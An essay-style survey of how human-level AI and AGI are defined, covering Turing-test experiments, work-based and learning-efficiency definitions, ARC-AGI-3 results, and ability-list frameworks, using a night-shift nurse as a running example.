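# Definitions of human-level AI and whether general intelligence requires human-machine integration

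## What "human-level" can mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs as well as people do across some stated range of abilities or tasks. Several companies have made it their goal, and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text) qualify. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed, replying in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of the case rests on standardised tests called benchmarks, and that a system can do well on those without being generally intelligent.

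More test results would probably not settle this dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reviews a similar one over a 2023 model and finds that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

### Level, likeness, breadth

AI is human-like if it works by processes similar to those of the human mind, and human-level if it performs as well as people do, by whatever means. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that neither implies the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. Psychologists use a software framework called ACT-R to simulate human memory closely enough to predict how long a person needs to recall a fact, but these simulations couldn't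 do a person's job.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Many writers treat it as a synonym for human-level AI, but a system can have breadth without human-level skill, or the reverse. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a Google DeepMind scale on which the chatbots of 2023 ranked at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", because they covered many domains but stayed below the median skilled person in most.

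People are not fully general either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives the example of very large sums, which machines do easily and most people can't do, and argues that human competence fits a narrow set of tasks that our surroundings and culture happen to supply. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theoretical definition. That seems right for a definition used in a theorem, but a sociological comparison is roughly what one wants when deciding whether a machine could take over a hospital shift.

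Superintelligence lies well above human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual picture of a ladder from narrow AI to human-level AGI to superintelligence. The distance between these levels depends on how they are defined. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its definition of superintelligence requires a system to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Real systems also improve unevenly. AI has already produced a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a research result about the equations of fluid flow, but Genewein and colleagues still think current models are not general enough for AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman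 at many things on arrival. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a related complaint from Chen that people often demand that an AGI know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human does.

Consciousness is also separate from the ability to perform tasks. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger and cold but would fail every task used to test for human-level AI, while a machine might pass them all without feeling anything. Google DeepMind's scale deliberately excludes consciousness, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. Subasioglu and Subasioglu emphasise inner organisation but also exclude consciousness, because nobody can measure it directly. Empathy is hard to classify because people use the word for both a skill and a feeling.

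### From Dartmouth to AGI

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, sets no level of human performance for machines to reach. It starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and it aims to have machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "simulate" suggests human-like AI and the aim of solving such problems suggests human-level AI, but the proposal does not separate the two. The last of its seven topics is creativity, where it offers the guess that imaginative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness guided by intuition. None of the topics concerns emotions or dealing with other people.

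Researchers then made confident predictions that proved wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the 1990s most AI researchers were building programs for particular jobs such as speech recognition, and many avoided the phrase "human level" for fear of looking like dreamers.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. These systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious", and they can lack any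 other competence "not strictly relevant to their application", so they would need empathy only if their job required it.

The phrase did not catch on until other people came up with it again. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", that he emailed friends for something less provocative, and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years later. "Strong AI" was already in use, but the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and calling other people's programs the opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude. Goertzel also had doubts about "general", since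 no real system will ever be totally general. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, he says he thought the term lacked pizazz.

Later definitions have added economic measures. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties AGI to economically valuable work, and METR notes other definitions that use 100 billion dollars of profit or 10 per cent growth in world output. Marcus objects that economic and benchmark definitions have lost the original idea of generality. He has a point about generality, because a company could reach a profit target with one very lucrative narrow product. But work was part of the idea from the start, since Gubrud's definition was about replacing people at their jobs.

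Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an illusion of consensus about AGI, in which people use the same term and assume they share a goal. They list eight notions of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do and whether its performance surprises people.

### Four choices, and one night shift

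Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides decisions about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions to consider. Another decision is whether good results are enough. A nurse's job shows how much these decisions matter. On a night shift, a nurse works out drug doses, writes notes, turns a patient who cannot turn over alone, decides whether a change in someone's breathing justifies waking a doctor, and sits with a frightened person.

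Whether a machine counts as "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with. For example, a machine that nursed only as well as the median adult would be useless to a hospital, because the median adult has never put in a drip. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as its standard, someone who could calculate doses but do little else of a nurse's job. METR's working definition uses expert level, which here means a trained nurse. If the comparison is with all of humanity, the machine must also beat the best neonatal nurse and the best psychiatric nurse.

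The same label can refer to different comparison groups. Genewein and colleagues equate the "Competent AGI" level of Google DeepMind's scale with the median human, while METR describes it as the median *skilled* human. For nursing tasks, that is the difference between someone with no training and a working nurse. The standard also rises over time because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people become more capable as their tools improve. A nurse today, for example, can look up a drug interaction in seconds.

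**Which abilities or tasks count.** Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition without physical tasks such as locomotion is not really general. *A Definition of AGI* omits motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Its definition and Hassabis's both exclude the physical parts of a nurse's job, such as turning a patient.

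Comforting the frightened patient is harder to classify. Reading fear in a face and finding the right words is cognitive work in the ordinary sense, but a list of cognitive skills such as memory, reasoning and mathematics could easily omit it. The word "most" is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises OpenAI's wording for not specifying which tasks qualify or how many make "most". If comforting people takes a tenth of the shift, a machine could fail at it completely and still do most of the nurse's work.

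Dropping social skill from a definition may not always make it easier for machines to meet. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated how strong several AI systems were on eight groups of abilities. Social cognition was among the strongest, while action planning and object permanence, the grasp that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. The estimates support this, although they come from test items, which are much more orderly than a hospital ward at night.

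**Results or inner processes.** Chen and colleagues judge machines the way people judge one another, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving rather than by inner processes. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied with an old thought experiment about a look-up table that holds a good reply to every possible typed exchange. The table's answers would be as good as a person's, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence was in whoever filled it in. Such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks its size doesn't matter, since the example only has to show that something can produce good output without being intelligent.

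This looks like a strong objection to defining *intelligence* by output alone. It is a much weaker objection to "human-level" as a description of attainment, because the table is stipulated to perform at human level. A machine nurse judged by results needs low error rates, patients who recover, and patients who say they felt listened to. If it is also judged by process, it has to achieve those results in something like the way a human nurse does, perhaps by working out what the patient is afraid of.

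There is also a practical reason to look inside the system. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure, since a machine may pass because its training data included the same material. This matters to a hospital that wants to know how well a machine will handle a patient unlike any in its training data.

**Whether the machine must work unaided.** Some expert surveys define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that suggests a dose for a nurse to check would not meet that standard, however good its suggestions. Autonomy can also mean starting work without a prompt. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", whereas Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Aguilera Briones takes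 no side on this but wants every definition to be explicit, so that a judge can tell whether prompted performance counts.

Genewein and colleagues consider, but do not adopt, a definition of superintelligence that compares a system alone with the same system plus a large group of people. If the two perform virtually identically, the people add nothing. One reason for dropping the definition is that it could wrongly suggest people have no role left. Even when people can add no cognitive work, someone still has to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile. The comparison seems useful well below superintelligence, though. On the ward, it would measure what the nurse contributes. Anyone who believes that general intelligence requires people and machines together must drop the "unaided" condition, since a joint system cannot meet it.

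With four comparison groups (median adult, educated adult, expert, all of humanity) and only two options for each of the other three choices, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 definitions of a human-level nurse. The same machine could meet some of them and fail others.

Must a machine have creativity, empathy and social skill to count as human-level? If so, can computation alone supply them, or does general intelligence require joining people and machines through an interface, anything from a keyboard to a brain implant?

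## Definitions by performance: conversation, work and learning new tasks

A definition by performance is based only on what a system does, regardless of how it works inside. The main versions differ on whether the system has to hold a conversation, do people's jobs or learn new tasks. Few mention creativity or social skill, but some implicitly require one or both.

### Conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Most people now call this the Turing test.

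The interrogator may ask about almost anything, including art. Turing's sample dialogue opens with a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it "never could write poetry". Many people would answer the same way, so a machine can pass without being creative, even if the interrogator tests for creativity.

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known recent experiments. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they used a simpler game in which the interrogator questions one witness at a time. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for humans. This version is easier for the machine because the interrogator cannot compare it side by side with a person.

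In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the full game with two witnesses. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

The systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMA-3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played some games with minimal instructions and others with a "persona" prompt, which told the model to write like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, keeps most replies under five words and doesn't know much. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

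| AI witness | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50 per cent would mean interrogators were guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than that in both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators weren't choosing at random.

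The persona prompt is open to criticism because GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities with and without it, yet its score doubled when it wrote like a shy teenager. Marcus and two co-authors similarly criticize Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. They think it relied on superficial cues and gullible judges.

Jones and Bergen reply that every verdict compares the machine with a real person, so a machine can't win on superficial tricks alone. This seems only partly right, because the comparison also depends on how interrogators expect an AI to sound. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they didn't expect an AI to be. Jones and Bergen also see no problem with people having written the prompt, since developers could train the model to behave the same way, and that seems correct.

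The test can also be too hard, because a machine has to hide some of its strengths to pass. One of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was ignorance of something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They mean that a machine resembles a human in conversation, not necessarily in how it thinks.

Interrogators in the Turing test mostly look for social skill. They asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half the games, but about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The test therefore implicitly requires social skill, although its rules don't mention it. But five minutes of small talk is a limited sample of that skill, and doesn't show whether a machine could calm a frightened patient or stay on good terms with a colleague for a year.

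### Work

Definitions based on work do not require a machine to pass as a person. The research group AI Impacts (2014), on its page about the meanings of "human-level AI", gives the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) used in its expert surveys. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group also instructs respondents to "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The definition ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody adopts it.

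Novelists, negotiators and nurses are all workers, so "every task" implies creativity and social skill beyond those of professionals. The jury clause narrows this requirement somewhat. Suppose that patients recover equally well with a machine nurse but many would still prefer a person. Respondents should ignore this preference if patients want a person simply because it is a person, but if they want one because human nurses notice more, the machine does not meet the definition.

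The survey leaves respondents to decide such cases themselves. This matters for any argument that empathy depends on something only people have, because under HLMI a human advantage in skill counts against the machine, but an advantage that consists in being human does not.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested a similar standard in 2005, writing that human-level systems should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. The charter sets a lower bar than HLMI, since it requires "most" work rather than every task and doesn't mention cost. It requires creativity and social skill only to the extent that most paid work does. A system that outperformed people at accounting, programming and logistics could still qualify if it were bad at therapy. The definition also leaves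 out unpaid care, such as comforting one's own child.

Google DeepMind's scale, from *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024), grades performance and breadth separately. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Virtuoso" at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. METR's description of "Competent" differs from the one in Genewein and colleagues' report. METR's is right, because the scale compares systems with people who have the skill in question.

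To count as general, a system has to perform at the given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues suggest that a test should include creativity and social intelligence, and they are more explicit about both than the other work-style definitions are. But "Competent AGI" requires competence at most cognitive tasks, so a system could still fail the social ones. Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, so a system can get a high rating without working alone, whereas HLMI requires it to work alone.

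These definitions do not specify how much the machine may cost. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it for the same cost as a person. Its example is a system that behaves just like a human but costs ten billion dollars a year to run. Such a system would not replace any workers, but it would show that human-level AI is possible, and a government might find one or two of them very useful. For questions about wages and employment, the relevant standard is AI that costs the same as a person.

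Quality raises a similar problem. AI Impacts considers machines that replace every hairdresser but give slightly worse haircuts for much less money. If these machines aren't human-level, then machines could replace everybody without ever reaching human level. If they are, it's hard to say how much worse the haircuts could get before the machines no longer qualified. Defining human level as whatever buyers prefer doesn't help. Companies already pay more for some microscopes than for some people, so many existing machines would qualify.

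### Learning new tasks

A machine might do every existing job and still be helpless when a new one comes along. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to capture the more general ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

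The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, which can be a program or a person. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a board game or a stock market. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

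$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. $\Upsilon$, the agent's intelligence, is the weighted sum of its rewards over all environments. For example, an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 13-bit program has 1/8,192. Raising the reward by 0.1 in the first environment therefore adds as much to the total as raising it by 0.8 in the second.

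The formula has no term for creativity or social skill. Social skill counts in principle, because an environment may contain other agents, but the weights probably make skill with people almost irrelevant. If it took a million bits to simulate one believable person, every environment containing such a person would have a weight of at most about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and an agent that was hopeless with people would lose almost none of its score.

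Nobody can calculate an exact score with the formula, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds that the complexity of an environment depends on which idealised computer runs the programs, and that a suitable choice of computer makes any agent score as optimal. The scale also makes no reference to people, so nobody can tell whether a score is at human level until someone works out a person's score.

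François Chollet, an AI researcher, restored the comparison with people in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objects that developers can make a system skilled at ordinary tests by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account the system's initial knowledge (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. If two players start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard at chess after 50 games while the other needs 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Bennett regards the definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

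Chollet also designed the ARC-AGI tests. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. As *PotARCin* (2026) explains, the examples are the "experience" here and the rule is the "skill". AI models now do very well on these puzzles, although some of that success may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour codes in its reasoning even though the prompt never gave them, so its training data evidently included similar puzzles.

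The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of short computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the scoring follows from this. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

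The foundation says people can solve all of the games, but it could include a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished. The human baseline for each level of a game comes only from players who completed that level, so "human level" here means the performance of people who succeed, which is higher than that of the median adult.

When the test came out, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's results table shows Claude Opus 5 scoring 30 per cent in late July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a setup with OpenAI's own memory features. On the second setup, at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more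 efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, and says that they did not. By November the table listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7.

Some of this may be due to the setup. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's version even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result on the standard setup. TNW adds that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent mixed the two setups, since Sol's score came from the standard one.

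OpenAI's setup seems the fairer comparison, though, because human players could remember what they were thinking a moment ago and the memory features contain no hints about the games. A better reason for caution is that developers may have trained models on many similar games, which would count as experience under Chollet's definition but wouldn't be reflected in the number of actions.

Cost also separates the two meanings of "human-level" that AI Impacts describes. The 99.9 per cent run cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars for each of the 55 games. Human players received about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, plus 5 dollars for each one they finished. Astra therefore performed at or above human level on these games, but cost far more than the human players did.

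ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are small, predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. They also leave out much of what people do. The designers deliberately excluded language and cultural symbols, and the games involve social skill only in that a player may have to recognise that an object on the screen is pursuing a goal. The definition behind the test is much broader, because "any skill a human can" acquire includes writing a good short story and comforting someone, which take creativity and social skill. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about one part of the definition, but it provides almost no evidence about creativity or social skill.

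### The claim that human level is already here

Chen and colleagues published their claim in February 2026, before most of these results. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson describes it, they look for breadth across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and for depth in each. The definition therefore explicitly includes creativity, but it covers social skill mainly through conversation.

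Chen and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly every human.

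Much of the argument consists of removing requirements. Besides perfection, they drop human-like thinking, speed, efficiency and profitability, which puts them at odds with both HLMI and Chollet. A passage quoted in the discussion at Daily Nous makes the disagreement with Chollet explicit: a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. This seems to be only a choice between two uses of the word "intelligent".

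The reply by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro mainly concerns what good performance proves. They cite an old experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also describe a study in which language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. When there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

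This second example is a good one, but it doesn't count against judging by performance, because confidence on thin evidence is a kind of bad performance that a test including such cases would detect. The three authors also cite an estimate that AI will add at most 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years. This is weaker evidence because it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, which respondents are told to ignore under the HLMI definition, as well as on what AI can do.

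They also object that current systems cope badly with novelty, and they attribute AI solutions to open mathematical problems largely to fast search through existing techniques. The forced Navier–Stokes proof is harder to explain this way, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are fairly direct evidence that the best models can now handle unfamiliar situations, at least tidy ones. This evidence does less to answer their doubts about reliability in messier settings, such as hospitals.

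In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the best explanation we have for human behaviour because we don't fully know how minds produce it. Engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, however, and this known mechanism already explains what the models do. For Vannacci, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

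It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. The standard would also mean that if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, human behaviour would no longer be evidence of intelligence, even though the behaviour would not have changed.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Chen and colleagues probably wouldn't mind the label, but readers who reject functionalism have little reason to accept their conclusion. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story raises the more awkward objection that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias when critics bring up tasks that need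 a body.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities and concludes that the answer to Chen and colleagues' question is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems about right. Chen and colleagues have a strong case if "almost all cognitive tasks" is read generously. But they don't show, or try to show, that machines meet HLMI, which requires machines to do every task without help and at lower cost than people.

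### Are people general?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, objects to the whole comparison, arguing that AGI and human-level AI can't be the same thing because humans are not general intelligences. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which Yann LeCun wrote with three colleagues, makes a similar case from evolution, arguing that people are good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and handling objects, and poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. On this view, he seems good only because other people are so bad at chess.

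Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis replied in 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their answer is convincing because, if unlimited resources were allowed, a home computer from the 1980s would also be general, since it could run any learning program ever written with enough memory and time.

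So if "general" means able to do anything, neither people nor machines are general. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that an unrestricted set of tasks would include problems that no algorithm can solve. LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a machine that excels at everything. But it is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter than LeCun and his co-authors suggest, because the formula above doesn't weight all environments equally.

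Chen and colleagues know about the objection but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. They assume that people are general and that Turing would have agreed. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, doubts the assumption about Turing, who had a precise notion of a universal computer but may never have thought of intelligence in the same way. Chen and colleagues' claim still holds if "general" means "about as broad as a person", which is what most people in the debate seem to mean.

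The objection is stronger when applied to creativity and social skill. If human abilities are a particular set produced by evolution, then that set includes reading faces and calming frightened people, much as a bat's includes echolocation. A machine could lack these skills and still be very general in some wider sense, but it could hardly match people across the whole range of what they do. The case for requiring social skill is therefore much stronger for "human-level AI" than for "general intelligence".

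## Definitions by a list of mental abilities

Some researchers define human-level AI by listing the abilities that make up a human mind. They test a machine on each ability and compare it with people, which gives an ability profile with a separate score for each. A profile can expose weaknesses that a test of overall performance hides, but only in the abilities listed. For example, a machine nurse might remember a patient's allergy all night because the whole conversation is still available to it, but have no memory of the patient the next evening.

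*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists 14 areas of competence. The paper grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, and Goertzel was one of its twelve authors. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors (including Marcus), lists ten domains. They come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to correlate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties chosen from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

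| List | Social skill | Emotion | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | An area of its own | An area of its own | Part of "building/creation" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Spread over three domains | Minor part of knowledge and vision | No domain; the nearest thing is fluency of ideas |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of the ten faculties | Part of social cognition and of speech | No faculty; some ingredients appear elsewhere |

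### Social skill and emotion

Abilities that involve other people take up the most space in the oldest list, by Adams and colleagues. Social interaction includes cooperation, competition, relationships and knowing what is appropriate. Emotion includes perceiving, expressing, understanding and controlling emotion, along with sympathy and empathy. Sympathy and empathy appear again, with theory of mind, in an area about modelling oneself and others, and altruism appears under motivation.

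Adams and his co-authors think a full AGI must have certain competences, but they say that science can't yet supply a precise list, and they don't recommend theirs over any other. So although their list includes empathy, they aren't claiming that AGI requires it. The list is meant to stop researchers from testing only what their test environment makes easy. One test they propose, which closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, requires a machine to learn video games it has never seen, but this test would miss most of the social abilities on the list. Another puts a robot or a simulated character in a preschool, where it would have to talk, deal with others and use its imagination.

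*A Definition of AGI* has no separate domain for social or emotional abilities. Theory of mind is part of reasoning and is worth 2 per cent of the total score. Cognitive empathy (understanding how people feel without necessarily sharing the feeling) comes under commonsense knowledge, which is also worth 2 per cent. Recognising emotions in faces comes under image captioning, one of five visual tasks that together earn up to 4 per cent.

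The sample questions are easy. In one, a shopper picks up a tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the machine has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. The empathy question is whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun. For the theory-of-mind points, a machine must also match human accuracy (about 86 per cent) on two published sets of questions. For the commonsense points, it must pass one test about the physical world and one about everyday morality, neither of which measures empathy directly.

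A machine that earned full marks everywhere except in these three areas would score 94 per cent. It would lose 2 points each for theory of mind, commonsense and vision. Failing even one of the five visual tasks limits a machine to 2 of the 4 points for vision. In practice the total would probably be a little lower, since some of the memory tests include questions about the motives of characters in stories. OpenAI's GPT-5 already had full marks for theory of mind and commonsense in 2025, but no item on the list tests whether a machine can calm somebody down.

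The low weights affect only how close to AGI a machine appears to be, though. *A Definition of AGI* reserves the term for a score of 100 per cent, so a machine at 94 per cent would not qualify. Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which abilities are on the list and how hard the tests are.

Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties. Eight, such as memory, attention and reasoning, are basic building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on the rest in a particular setting. Burnell and colleagues expect that a machine with a serious weakness in any of the ten would be unable to do some things most people can.

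Social cognition has three parts here. Social perception means reading faces, voices and body language. Theory of mind covers other people's emotions, beliefs and intentions. Social skills include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could be harmful, but include them because people can do both.

The framework's list of abilities doesn't include sympathy or empathy by name. The framework measures what a machine can do, and classes how it tends to behave towards people as one of its "propensities", which need separate tests. Ability and tendency can differ: a con artist may be much better at reading people than a shy nurse, but most patients would still prefer the nurse. Anyone who says that machines lack empathy should therefore explain whether they mean an ability, a tendency or a feeling, because only a missing ability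 would count against a machine on this definition.

### Creativity

Adams and colleagues come closest to requiring creativity. Their "building/creation" area includes forming new concepts, inventing things with words, and putting physical objects together. They would also hesitate to call a machine human-level if it couldn't create a new concept when the situation required one, even if it answered questions far better than Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

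In *A Definition of AGI*, the ability closest to creativity is fluency, worth up to 6 per cent of the total score. The tasks include listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, or ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. Testers compare the number and originality of the answers with those of a typical well-educated adult. Generating images and short videos earns up to 3 per cent more, as a rough measure of imagination. The writing tests require clear sentences, paragraphs and essays, so a machine could get full marks on them without writing a story.

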